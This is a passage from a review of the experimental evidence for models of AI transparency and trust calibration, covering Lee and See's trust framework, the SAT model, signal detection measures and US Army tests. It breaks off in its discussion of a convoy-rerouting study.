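# Experimental evidence for models of AI transparency and trust calibration in human-machine teams

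## What the models of transparency and trust calibration claim

In human-machine teaming, a person and a partly autonomous system share a task and depend on each other's output. Pilots work this way with autopilots, and soldiers with robots that carry supplies or scout ahead. Much of the research concerns a simpler partner, the decision aid, which recommends a choice that a person then accepts or rejects. Specialists in human factors, the applied science of how people work with equipment, have built models of how to get people to accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. The models rest on transparency, which means showing the user a system's goals, reasoning, limits or expected outcomes. According to the models, a user who has this information will trust the system about as much as it deserves, and will therefore use it well.

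### Accepting and rejecting advice

An operator supervising several uncrewed vehicles might need to send one to search a boat. A planning aid recommends vehicle A, although vehicle B is closer. The aid may be right because A has a camera that B lacks, or it may be wrong, perhaps because it relied on a weather report that is hours old. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) discusses similar choices and sorts the possible results as follows.

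| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is correct | Proper use (a "hit") | Disuse (a "miss") |
| Recommendation is wrong | Misuse (a "false alarm") | Proper disuse (a "correct rejection") |

The terms misuse and disuse come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, and the terms in brackets come from signal detection theory, a method for analysing how well people tell a signal from noise. The hit rate is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong ones that the operator rejects. Transparency is supposed to raise both. Neither rate is very informative alone, because an operator who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate and a correct rejection rate of zero.

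Both kinds of failure occur outside the laboratory. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review on which most later work builds, gives an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground without the crew ever intervening. At some paper mills, operators refused to use automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

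### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See explain such failures partly through trust, which they define as the attitude of expecting that a system will help achieve one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, the act of using the system's output. (Chen and colleagues call the acceptance of a recommendation "compliance".) An intention comes between trust and reliance, and in Lee and See's account trust guides reliance without fully determining it. The operator may trust the aid but still pick vehicle B because they are confident in their own judgement, or doubt the aid but accept vehicle A because they have no time to check. In one driving study that Lee and See review, errors by a navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who had more confidence in themselves.

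Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) traces the idea to a 1987 paper by Muir. Lee and See draw it as a graph with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Trust equals capability on the diagonal. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and may lead to misuse, while distrust lies below it and may lead to disuse.

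Matching trust to capability on average is a weak standard, though, and Lee and See add two properties. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Specificity is whether people trust the right part of the system (functional specificity) or trust it at the right moment and in the right situation (temporal specificity).

An invented example shows why these matter. Suppose the planning aid picks the best vehicle nine times in ten in clear weather and six times in ten in fog, and that half of all missions take place in fog. Trust has no natural unit, so the operator's expected success rate stands in for it here. An operator who always expects 75 per cent is perfectly calibrated on average but trusts the aid too much in fog and too little in clear weather. An operator who lowers that expectation only to 72 per cent when the fog comes in has reacted at the right time but with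 poor resolution. Functional specificity concerns differences between the aid's functions. If the aid estimates travel times well but camera coverage badly, the operator should accept its arrival times and check its camera coverage estimates.

Calibration also takes time. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation describes the way trust changes after a fault. In the simplest equation of that type, trust *T* moves towards the level *C* that the system's current capability deserves, at a speed proportional to the gap between them:

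d*T*/d*t* = (*C* − *T*) / τ

The time constant τ measures how slowly the operator's trust adjusts. When τ is large, the operator keeps trusting an aid that has begun to fail, or keeps doubting one that has been repaired. In 1994, Lee and Moray fitted a time-series model of this family that accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance. However, the equation leaves out the effect of reliance on trust. An operator who stops using an automatic controller also stops seeing how it performs, and Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust often fails to recover fully after reliability improves.

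### What the operator needs to know

Lee and See divide the knowledge that helps people calibrate their trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how the system works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and what they meant it to do. In the vehicle example, these would be the aid's record of good and bad choices, its method of weighing speed against sensors, and the use its designers built it for, searches at sea.

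Some evidence suggests that people can work with a defect once they understand it. Lee and See cite findings that a small fault with unpredictable effects damages trust more than a large but constant error, and that people will keep using faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand.

In the same review, however, Lee and See argue that people take in information about a system through analysis, analogy with things they already know, and feeling, with feeling playing the largest role. Surface features can therefore change trust even when capability has not changed. In one study they cite, pilots became more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. Lee and See say that making information available will not by itself ensure appropriate trust, and their first recommendation to designers is to aim for "appropriate trust, not greater trust". They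 add that a simpler, less capable system might sometimes be the better choice if people can judge it more accurately.

### Two opposite meanings of "transparency"

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, distinguish two opposite senses of "transparency". Seeing-into transparency means that the operator can observe the system's goals, activities and inner workings. Seeing-through transparency means that the system works so smoothly that the operator does not notice it, like a clean window. Engineers of computer networks and remote-controlled machinery commonly use the second sense. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, find a similar ambiguity in debates about AI.

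Skraaning and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Boeing 737 MAX. Its automatic function MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. MCAS ran in the background, and the flight crew manual did not mention it. On two flights the sensor gave false readings, the pilots struggled to counter a system they could not see, and both aircraft crashed. Seeing-into transparency might have helped them a great deal. But it is sometimes right to hide how a system works. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently, and Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to show drivers its reasoning. The models of trust calibration all concern seeing-into transparency, which is what "transparency" means from here on.

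### The SAT model

The most influential attempt to specify what a system should disclose is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT model, which Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014 and which researchers there and elsewhere have since tested. An "agent" here is software or a robot that senses its surroundings and pursues goals with some independence. The model sorts the information on the operator's display into three levels:

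- Level 1 covers current goals and actions. The display shows the agent's state, what it is trying to achieve and what it proposes to do: vehicle A's planned route to the boat, say, with its fuel and speed.
- Level 2 covers reasoning, including the constraints and trade-offs behind the proposal. Chen and colleagues describe a design in which a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle can arrive, and in which the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. The operator can see at a glance why the aid passed over the closest vehicle.
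- Level 3 covers projected outcomes and their uncertainty: when vehicle A should arrive, how likely the search is to succeed, and what might upset the forecast, such as an old weather report.

The three-part scheme comes from Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Endsley distinguished perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The SAT levels describe what an interface shows rather than what a person knows. Each of Endsley's levels also builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues allow a designer to leave a level out. An operator in a hurry, for example, might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, not the reasoning.

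The model also draws on the beliefs-desires-intentions framework from computer science and on the trio of purpose, process and performance. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) summarises an agent's beliefs as its information about the world, its desires as the goals it might pursue, and its intentions as the goals it has committed to.

These borrowings do not fit together neatly. All three members of the trio appear in level 1, and Chen and colleagues list the agent's "history of past performance" under both level 2 and level 3. Two designers could therefore follow the model and build quite different level 2 displays. This kind of ambiguity, which Skraaning and colleagues criticize, makes it harder to compare experiments.

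Chen and colleagues predict that transparency will lead operators to place low trust in unreliable systems, moderate trust in middling ones and high trust in excellent ones. Transparency therefore doesn't always raise trust, since an operator who learns that an aid is unreliable should trust it less. The model's developers later qualified this prediction in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), arguing that showing uncertainty can raise trust in a less reliable agent because the operator learns that the agent can recognize its limits.

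The two predictions are compatible only if trust has specificity, meaning that an operator can trust the planning aid as a whole and its individual recommendations to different degrees. The operator might trust the aid more overall because it flags its doubtful recommendations, but trust each flagged recommendation less. A single questionnaire score for trust in "the system" would combine the two, so a rise in that score would be hard to interpret.

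### Lyons's two-way model

*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) proposed a broader scheme for robots a year before the SAT model. Half of the scheme, which Lyons calls robot-to-human transparency, covers what the robot should convey about itself and its surroundings. This half has four parts: an intentional model (why the robot exists and how it will generally behave towards people), a task model (its current goal, progress, abilities and errors), an analytical model (how it reaches decisions) and an environment model (what it has registered about terrain, weather, threats and time pressure).

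His example is a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot. The hovering makes sense to an operator who knows that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but looks like a fault to one who believes it is returning to base.

The other half, robot-of-human transparency, covers what the robot conveys about its understanding of the human: who is responsible for which task, and whether the person seems overloaded, frustrated or tired. The original SAT model has no counterpart to this, but its 2018 restatement moved in this direction by adding two-way communication between person and agent. Lyons also expected training to provide some of the transparency, since explanations of why a robot exists or how it analyses data need not take up screen space during a mission.

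Lyons conceded that few studies had yet examined how transparency affects performance. In one study he cites in support, people using an imperfect target-detection aid regained their trust faster after its errors when the experimenters had explained why it erred. He counts this as calibration, but faster recovery means more trust, which is better calibrated only if the aid deserved it.

### The causal chain

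Other frameworks keep appearing, among them the taxonomy of Zou and Borst (2026), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*. Underneath the differences in vocabulary, the models described here share one causal story. Chen and colleagues come closest to stating it whole. It has four links:

1. Disclosure produces understanding. An operator who sees the aid's goals, reasoning and forecasts comes to know what it is doing and where it is likely to fail.
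2. Understanding produces calibrated trust. The operator's trust rises and falls with the aid's real capability.
3. Calibrated trust produces appropriate reliance. The operator accepts vehicle A when A is the right choice and rejects it when it is not.
4. Appropriate reliance produces better team performance. More boats get searched, sooner and with fewer mistakes.

Each link is a separate empirical claim, and the theorists themselves give reasons to doubt every one. Link 1 requires people to absorb what the display shows. Chen and colleagues expect extra information to add to the operator's workload, and they spend several pages on how badly people interpret probabilities, which are the main content of level 3. The detailed pictures are evidence against link 2, because they made pilots more compliant without making the aid any better. Skraaning and colleagues add that trust has many bases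 unrelated to disclosure.

Link 3 is easy to make true by definition. In their full table of outcomes, Chen and colleagues label every correct acceptance and every correct rejection "calibrated trust". The 2018 paper and Bhaskara likewise describe calibration in terms of accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. By that definition, an operator who decides by tossing a coin has calibrated trust about half the time. If calibrated trust means appropriate reliance, no experiment could find one without the other, so researchers can test the link only if they measure trust separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain.

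As for link 4, an operator who correctly rejects vehicle A must still find a better option. Chen and colleagues' table has a separate row for people who override a wrong recommendation and then make a wrong adjustment themselves. The time spent reading explanations may also outweigh the benefit of avoiding errors.

Finally, transparency can improve decisions without going through the middle links of the chain. Suppose the display shows that the aid chose vehicle A because of a six-hour-old weather report. The operator looks out of the window, sees fog and picks another vehicle. The disclosure improved the decision by letting the operator check the aid's reasoning, and their general attitude towards the aid may have played no part. If people mostly use transparent displays in this way, the displays could still improve decisions even if links 2 and 3 both failed.

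## What an experiment must show to validate such a model

Testing a model of transparency requires first verifying that the interface implements the model, and then validating the model by checking that the effects it predicts occur. Suppose a level 2 display for the vehicle-planning aid, which should show the aid's reasoning, also includes estimated arrival times, which belong to level 3. If operators then choose better, nobody can tell whether the reasoning or the arrival times helped them, and if they don't, the model's defenders can reply that the display never implemented the model.

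Skraaning and colleagues found this problem in the early tests of the SAT model. Some displays put one level's content at another level or repeated it at several, and even interfaces from the laboratory that developed the model differed from one another. They concluded that poor verification was hindering validation.

Once an interface does express its model, an experiment still has to rule out other explanations for what it finds. That takes seven things:

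1. a control condition without the disclosure;
2. random assignment of people to displays, or of the order in which they use them;
3. a check that people took the information in;
4. machine errors frequent enough to measure how people handle them;
5. a comparison of trust with the machine's known reliability;
6. a test of whether trust carries the effect from disclosure to behaviour;
7. repetition with other tasks and with trained users.

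An experiment can be useful without all seven. One that doesn't measure trust may still show that a display improves decisions, but not that it does so by calibrating trust.

### A fair comparison

Researchers often compare level 1 with levels 1 and 2 together, and then with all three. If performance improves with each added level, more disclosure is better than less, but it may not be better than none. The level 1 panel may have slowed operators down, and the later levels may only have made up for the lost time. Skraaning and colleagues therefore ask for a baseline condition. In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi built a meta-analysis around such comparisons, in which one group receives a type of information and the control group does not.

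A second baseline is the score the person and the aid would each achieve alone. If the aid is right on 75 per cent of missions, an operator who accepts all its advice scores 75 per cent without using any judgement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the better of the two solo scores as the baseline. A team that scores lower has gained nothing from combining the person and the aid, however much it improved on the control group.

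Random assignment keeps researchers from mistaking differences between people for effects of the display. If operators chose their own display, the careful ones might choose the one that discloses more, and their care would raise its score. When everyone uses both displays, the order also has to vary, or practice will improve the results for whichever comes second. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose vehicles for 100 missions with less disclosure and 100 with more, and balanced the order across participants. They also randomly split the students into a group that saw the aid's confidence and one that did not, and matched the order of missions across the two groups.

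Using people as their own controls is especially useful here because some people trust machines far more readily than others. But 49 of the 96 papers surveyed in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) only compared different people with one another.

### Whether people took the information in

Operators can ignore a panel even if it is on the screen all day. If they do, and disclosure has no effect, the result is evidence against the display, or perhaps against link 1 of the causal chain, but it does not test the later links. Asking people whether they understood is a weak check. Rajabiyazdi cites a 2019 study by Adhikari and colleagues in which people who saw more of a system's reasoning reported understanding it better but performed worse. Asking operators which factor the aid overlooked, or on which missions they expect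 it to fail, is a better check.

Wischnewski and colleagues warn that people may rely on a system merely because it comes with additional information, whatever that information is. A positive result therefore may not mean that the content of the information mattered. An experimenter can test this by giving one group an equally detailed panel of information unrelated to the recommendation.

Participants also need enough information to decide well in principle. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, propose testing whether a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best choice from what the experimenters provided. That person would need to know roughly how often each outcome occurs, how the display relates to the outcome, and how the experimenters will score each choice. Of 39 studies that reported flaws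 in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 met this standard in any condition.

The scoring rule should judge a decision by the information the operator had at the time, rather than by how it turned out. Someone who takes an umbrella on a 60 per cent forecast of rain has not decided badly because the day stays dry. Operators also need to know how serious each kind of error is. If they don't know whether sending the wrong vehicle is worse than overruling a good recommendation, they will make different guesses, and the experimenter may mistake those guesses for good or bad judgement.

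### Separating sensitivity from the lean towards agreeing

Signal detection theory offers two measures that pull apart what a plain accuracy score combines. Correct advice counts as the signal. *H* is the hit rate, and *F* is the false alarm rate, which equals 1 minus the correct rejection rate:

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. The theory assumes that the operator forms an impression of how sound each recommendation is. Correct recommendations look sounder on average, but the bell curves of impressions for correct and wrong recommendations overlap. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two peaks, and is zero when the operator cannot tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. The operator accepts any recommendation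 that looks sounder than some cut-off. Response bias (*c*) is the position of that cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks, and a negative value means the operator is biased towards accepting recommendations.

Here are invented results for two displays. Accuracy is *r* × *H* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *F*), where *r* is the share of recommendations that are correct.

| | Display A | Display B |
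|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.62 | 1.90 |
| Response bias (*c*) | −0.23 | −0.70 |
| Accuracy when 75% of advice is correct | 81.8% | 86.3% |
| Accuracy when 50% of advice is correct | 78.5% | 77.5% |

With advice that is 75 per cent reliable, display B gives higher accuracy and sensitivity than display A. But of the 25 wrong recommendations in every 100, operators catch 18 with display A and only 15 with display B. Accuracy is higher with B because operators accept about 71 of the 75 good recommendations, against 64 with A. A paper could therefore truthfully report that accuracy rose even though people caught fewer of the machine's errors, and catching errors is often why a person is in the loop. At 50 per cent reliability, display A gives higher accuracy. The two displays tie on accuracy when about 55 per cent of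 the advice is correct.

The ranking also depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. Per 100 missions at 75 per cent reliability, users of B accept 10 wrong recommendations and reject about 4 good ones, while users of A accept 7 wrong ones and reject about 11 good ones. A is the better display if a wrong acceptance does more than two and a half times the damage of a wrong rejection.

Accuracy can rise without any gain in sensitivity. If the users of display A became as ready to agree as the users of B but no better at judging advice, their hit rate would be 0.934 and their correct rejection rate 0.545. At 75 per cent reliability, their accuracy would rise from 81.8 to 83.7 per cent, and the whole gain would come from agreeing more often.

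Whether a shift in the cut-off *c* is good or bad depends on the machine's reliability, *r*, and how serious each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally serious, the most accurate cut-off is *c* = ln[(1 − *r*)/*r*] / d′. For display A at 75 per cent reliability, this is about −0.68, so its users, at −0.23, agree too rarely. At 50 per cent reliability, the best cut-off is zero, and users of both displays agree too readily.

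Display A's two rates match those Tatasciore and colleagues measured with their sparser display in the group that saw no confidence information. With the fuller display, the hit rate rose to 0.91 and sensitivity and trust also increased, but the correct rejection rate barely changed (0.73). *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a more recent experiment with a similar design, found that fuller disclosure increased people's bias towards agreeing, with no detectable gain in sensitivity or correct rejections.

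### How often the machine should fail

The correct rejection rate depends only on the missions where the aid is wrong. An aid that is 98 per cent reliable makes about two errors in 100 missions, and with two errors an operator's rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Tatasciore and colleagues chose 75 per cent reliability, which gave them 25 errors per display and stayed above about 70 per cent, the level at which people become likely to rely on automation.

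Too few errors by the aid also distort d′. It can't be calculated when someone never accepts a wrong recommendation, because *z*(0) is infinite, so Tatasciore and colleagues replace a rate of 0 with 0.5/*n*, where *n* is the number of wrong recommendations. A perfect operator then gets a false alarm rate of 0.02 if the aid erred 25 times, but 0.10 if it erred five times. This makes d′ about 0.8 lower in the second case, although the operator made no mistake in either.

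The value of d′ also depends on how the data are averaged. The formula gives 1.62 when applied to the average rates of 0.85 and 0.72, but Tatasciore and colleagues report 1.79 because they averaged the participants' individual d′ scores. Comparing a d′ reported in one paper with a d′ recalculated from another paper's average rates could therefore show a difference caused only by the averaging method.

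Participants who see an aid fail on every fourth mission have good reason to stay alert, unlike operators of a system that fails once a year. Experiments with frequent errors may therefore overestimate how often operators catch errors in the workplace.

### Why more trust is not better calibration

Wischnewski and colleagues excluded from their survey any study that only compared trust with and without an explanation. Without knowing how reliable the system is, nobody can judge whether a rise in trust was appropriate. Suppose an aid is right 70 per cent of the time, and a new display raises the accuracy operators expect from 60 to 85 per cent. The gap between trust and reliability then grows from 10 points to 15.

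Averaging over operators can hide miscalibration, just as averaging over clear and foggy missions can. If an aid is right 75 per cent of the time, and half the operators expect 95 per cent while the other half expect 55, the average expectation matches the aid's accuracy even though every operator is off by 20 points.

Trust can rise without good reason in real experiments too. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) gave participants mock AI advice on classifying images and made the advice worse for part of the session. They expected trust to fall, but participants reported more trust and less distrust after that part.

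*How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) tries to infer calibration from the trust rating alone. It treats moderate to high trust as healthy, low trust as undertrust, and "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust. This might give designers a rough warning, but it fails as a measure of calibration because complete trust is reasonable for a pocket calculator and reckless for a ten-day weather forecast.

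### Ways of measuring calibration

Researchers have no agreed procedure. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, count the lack of standard protocols among the reasons why trust is hard to study. The main options are these:

| Measure | What researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, compared between systems | See whether people rate a reliable system above an unreliable one | People may overtrust both |
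| Questionnaire, correlated with reliability | See whether ratings follow changes in reliability | Ratings may follow too strongly or too weakly |
| Gap score | Subtract estimated trustworthiness from estimated trust | The two scales have no common unit |
| Trust in each item | Compare a yes-or-no answer with the quality of that item | The result depends on where "good" begins |
| Reliance by trial | Compare acceptances and rejections with the right answers | Behaviour has causes other than trust |
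| Self-assessment | Ask people whether their trust is appropriate | People who overtrust rarely know it |

Comparing ratings between systems is the most common approach in Wischnewski and colleagues' survey, but they advise against it. In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) instead looked at how much each person's trust changes when reliability changes. They acknowledged that a large change may be an overreaction.

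A gap score subtracts an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed that monitors trust during use, reports overtrust when this score passes a threshold. The designers choose the threshold and recommend a lower one where the risks are higher. The subtraction also assumes that equal scores for trust and trustworthiness mean the same thing. Wischnewski and colleagues doubt this, since neither trust nor capability can be observed directly and researchers measure them on different scales. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking operators to estimate the aid's success rate, but that estimate covers only the part of trust that concerns performance.

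Asking users about each item separately gets closer to measuring specificity, which means trusting the right recommendation at the right moment. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) asked users of a language model agent whether they trusted each plan it made. It counted trust as calibrated if the user trusted a plan with a quality score of 5 or distrusted one with a lower score. This treats a plan that scores 4 the same as a much worse one, and a user who distrusts every plan will look well calibrated whenever most plans score below 5.

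Self-assessment is the weakest measure on the list, because an operator who knew they trusted the aid too much would presumably trust it less. At least one survey of users still depends on self-assessment.

The timing of a trust questionnaire affects its results. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) notes that most studies measured trust only once, at the end. It tracked trust in 75 people over 40 trials and found that trust changed more after the aid failed than after it succeeded. A questionnaire given only at the end may therefore mostly reflect whether the aid failed in the last few minutes.

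### Measuring reliance trial by trial

Counting how often operators accept or reject an aid's advice avoids questionnaires, but it overstates the aid's influence. An operator who had already chosen vehicle A and then accepts the aid's recommendation of A has not relied on the aid. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a remedy from earlier work, which is to record the person's own choice before showing the advice and then record the final choice. One resulting score is the proportion of cases in which a person starts out wrong and switches to correct advice.

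Asking people for a first choice before they see the AI's advice changes how they respond to it. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports this effect in a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. An experiment that collects first choices may therefore find fewer accepted errors than the same display would produce in normal use. Peters and Scharlau reduced this problem by collecting the unaided choices in a separate session at least a day earlier.

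Guo and colleagues raise a deeper difficulty, which an invented example illustrates. An aid is right on 80 of 100 missions. The operator wrongly rejects 10 good recommendations, rejects 5 bad ones and accepts the other 15 bad ones, making 75 correct decisions. Of the 25 mistakes, 15 come from accepting bad recommendations, which suggests that the operator relies on the aid too much. Yet accepting every recommendation would have produced 80 correct decisions, which suggests that the operator relies on it too little. The real problem is that the operator doesn't distinguish well between good and bad recommendations, since only 5 of the 15 they rejected were bad.

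They define reliance as the probability of following the aid when it disagrees with the person's own judgement, and they split the lost performance into two parts. Suppose an operator scores 81, while an ideal decision-maker who sees both opinions and the details of each case would score 90. Suppose also that an ideal decision-maker who had to follow the aid exactly as often as this operator does, but could pick the best occasions for it, would score 87. The 3 points between 90 and 87 are lost by following the aid too often or too seldom, and the 6 points between 87 and 81 are lost by following it on the wrong occasions. Telling operators to trust the aid more or less could recover at most the 3 points, while a display that helps them spot bad advice could recover the 6.

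All these methods require knowing which advice was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that many real decisions have no right answer. Their example is a hiker in fog who follows an AI's correct advice about the shortest path, finds no shelter there when a storm breaks, slips and is hurt. The advice was accurate, but calibration scores don't measure whether the hiker should have been looking for the shortest path at all. This objection limits where the models apply more than it undermines experiments on them. Choosing vehicles under fixed rules does have right answers, but success there is weak evidence about decisions whose goals are in dispute.

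### Whether trust carries the effect

Researchers usually run a mediation analysis to estimate how much of a display's benefit comes through trust. In another invented example, disclosure raises the hit rate by 6 percentage points and trust by 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Among people with the same display, each extra point of trust is associated with a hit rate 2 percentage points higher. Trust then accounts for 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 percentage points of the gain. The other 5.4 have some other cause, perhaps that operators used the display to check the aid's reasoning.

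Even the 0.6 is uncertain, because the experimenters assigned the displays at random but not the trust, so people who trust more may differ in other ways. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that an overloaded operator might accept advice just to save effort. The trust ratings could also be a result of how well the decisions had gone, since Tatasciore and colleagues collected them after each block of 100 missions and gave feedback after every mission.

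The analysis also needs separate measures of trust and reliance, but Benk and Sokol note that researchers often measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow the AI. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) instead measures and analyses separately whether people find the error in a system's reasoning, whether they agree with its verdict, and how much they report trusting it.

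A more convincing test changes trust without telling people anything new about the quality of the advice, then checks whether reliance changes. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Jensen and colleagues that came close to this. People saw a more human-like system as more benevolent, but they did not behave differently towards it. Few of the 96 papers in the survey examined the psychological process behind calibration.

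### Other tasks and trained users

A good experiment shows only that a particular display helped a particular group of people with a particular task. Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed papers reporting 61 laboratory studies, 40 online studies and no field studies. Of the laboratory studies, 29 explicitly recruited students and eight recruited experts, and some used students for specialist work such as screening baggage. Training helps, but a student with an hour's practice lacks a professional's independent knowledge of when a recommendation looks odd. One study in the survey found experts less willing than lay people to rely on automation.

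Experiments also differ in what participants have at stake. Lee and See's definition implies that trust requires having something to lose. If so, an experiment without consequences may not involve trust. Rajabiyazdi accepted only experiments with some uncertainty and vulnerability. The stake is often a small sum of money, such as the performance bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars that Tatasciore and colleagues offered.

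Repeating an experiment also guards against chance findings. An experimenter who measures six independent outcomes, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, has about a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one apparent effect of a display that does nothing. If the paper reports only the successful outcome, readers can't tell that the others were measured. Rajabiyazdi found incomplete and selective reporting when assembling experiments for the meta-analysis. With enough fully reported repetitions, analysts can calculate a prediction interval as well as the average effect. This interval is the range in which the effect in a new setting will probably fall.

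## The US Army's tests of the SAT model

The researchers who built the SAT model tested it with three simulated partners: a planner for uncrewed vehicles, a robot that carries a squad's supplies, and a software agent that reroutes convoys. They reviewed this work in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* and concluded that the model is effective for "proper calibration of trust". Bhaskara in 2017 and Skraaning and colleagues in 2020 reviewed many of the same experiments and found mixed results. The experiments provide good evidence that a more transparent display can improve decisions, but very little that it does so by calibrating trust.

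### Planning missions for uncrewed vehicles

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, put college students in charge of several uncrewed vehicles in a simulator. For each mission, a planning agent offered two plans, A and B, and recommended A. Participants weighed the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities and chose a plan. Before each mission, they received four intelligence messages, two of which were relevant. Everyone completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block. In three of the eight missions in each block, plan A was the wrong choice because of outside information such as the commander's intent.

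The least detailed display showed only the plan. The next one added the agent's reasons, in a text box and a wheel-shaped chart whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The most detailed display also marked which information was uncertain, with see-through wedges and vehicle icons and with sentences such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

Bhaskara reports that adding the agent's reasons raised the hit rate, or how often people used good advice, by 11 percentage points, to 87 per cent. Adding information about where the agent was unsure raised it by only 2 more points, which was not a significant difference. The rate of correct rejections, or how often people caught bad advice, rose by 12 points with the reasons, to 67 per cent, and by another 14 with the uncertainty information, to 81 per cent.

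These rates imply that people with the sparsest display chose correctly on about 68 per cent of missions, when accepting plan A every time would have scored 62.5 per cent. With the fullest display they reached about 86 per cent. Sensitivity rose with each fuller display while response bias hardly changed, so people were judging the advice better, not just agreeing with it more. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in response time or workload. This result is the programme's strongest support for the SAT model.

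However, this finding is based on only three bad recommendations per person per display, compared with 25 in the later Australian experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues.

The trust results are harder to interpret. Mercado and colleagues analysed two parts of a trust questionnaire. Trust in the agent's analysis of information was the same with all three displays, as they had expected, because the information on the screen was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Trust in the agent's decisions rose, but only between the sparsest display and the fullest. By the same reasoning, it should have stayed constant too, because the agent was right five times out of eight in every block. Either people trusted its decisions too little with the sparsest display or too much with the fullest, and a seven-point rating scale can't show which.

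Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a changed interface, reporting it first in a 2016 conference paper and then in full in 2020. They moved most of the information below the map, into text and sliding bars, and separated forecasts from uncertainty. One display gave the agent's reasons, the next added each plan's projected success, and the last added uncertainty and the assumption the agent had made to deal with it. In one example, the operator read that the length of a search was uncertain and that the agent had assumed it would be short. Performance was again best with the display that gave the most information.

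Other findings were not replicated. According to the 2018 paper, people took significantly longer to respond as the display showed more information, unlike in the earlier study. Trust in the agent's ability to analyse information also rose, whereas Mercado and colleagues had found no change on that part of the questionnaire. Bhaskara adds that the 2016 paper gave no statistics for its hit rates, and that participants rated the display with uncertainty as the least usable. Because even the sparsest display included the agent's reasons, the experiment could not test the finding that reasons help.

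### Keeping track of a supply robot

The second project studied the Autonomous Squad Member, a robotic mule that carries supplies for soldiers on foot and chooses its own route to a rally point. Selkowitz and colleagues asked participants to watch a virtual environment for threats while following the robot's state on a display. Each participant used four displays in varying order. One showed basic information, and the others successively added the robot's reasons, its forecasts of time and resource use, and its uncertainty. When the robot met an obstacle, the simulation paused and participants answered questions about what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. These questions test the first link of the causal chain, from disclosure to understanding, more directly than anything in the planning experiments.

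People predicted the robot's future state better when the display included forecasts than with either of the two sparser displays. They also understood the robot's reasoning better than when the display gave reasons without forecasts. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further improvement.

Adding level 2 information to the basic display did not measurably improve comprehension. This result fits the SAT model poorly, because level 2 is meant to help people comprehend the agent's reasoning. The design of the displays may explain it. According to the 2018 paper, the basic display already showed the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, so the comparison between levels 1 and 2 may have been partly between two displays of reasoning.

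Trust followed a similar pattern. It was highest with the forecasts, and significantly higher than with the two sparser displays. It fell slightly when uncertainty was added, though that drop could have been due to chance. Workload did not differ. Participants only monitored the robot and had no recommendations to accept or reject, so the experiment could not show whether their extra trust led them to use the robot better.

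### Rerouting a convoy

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested something very close to telling operators that a recommendation rests on an old report. The extra information made people worse at rejecting bad advice, although it would be expected to help.

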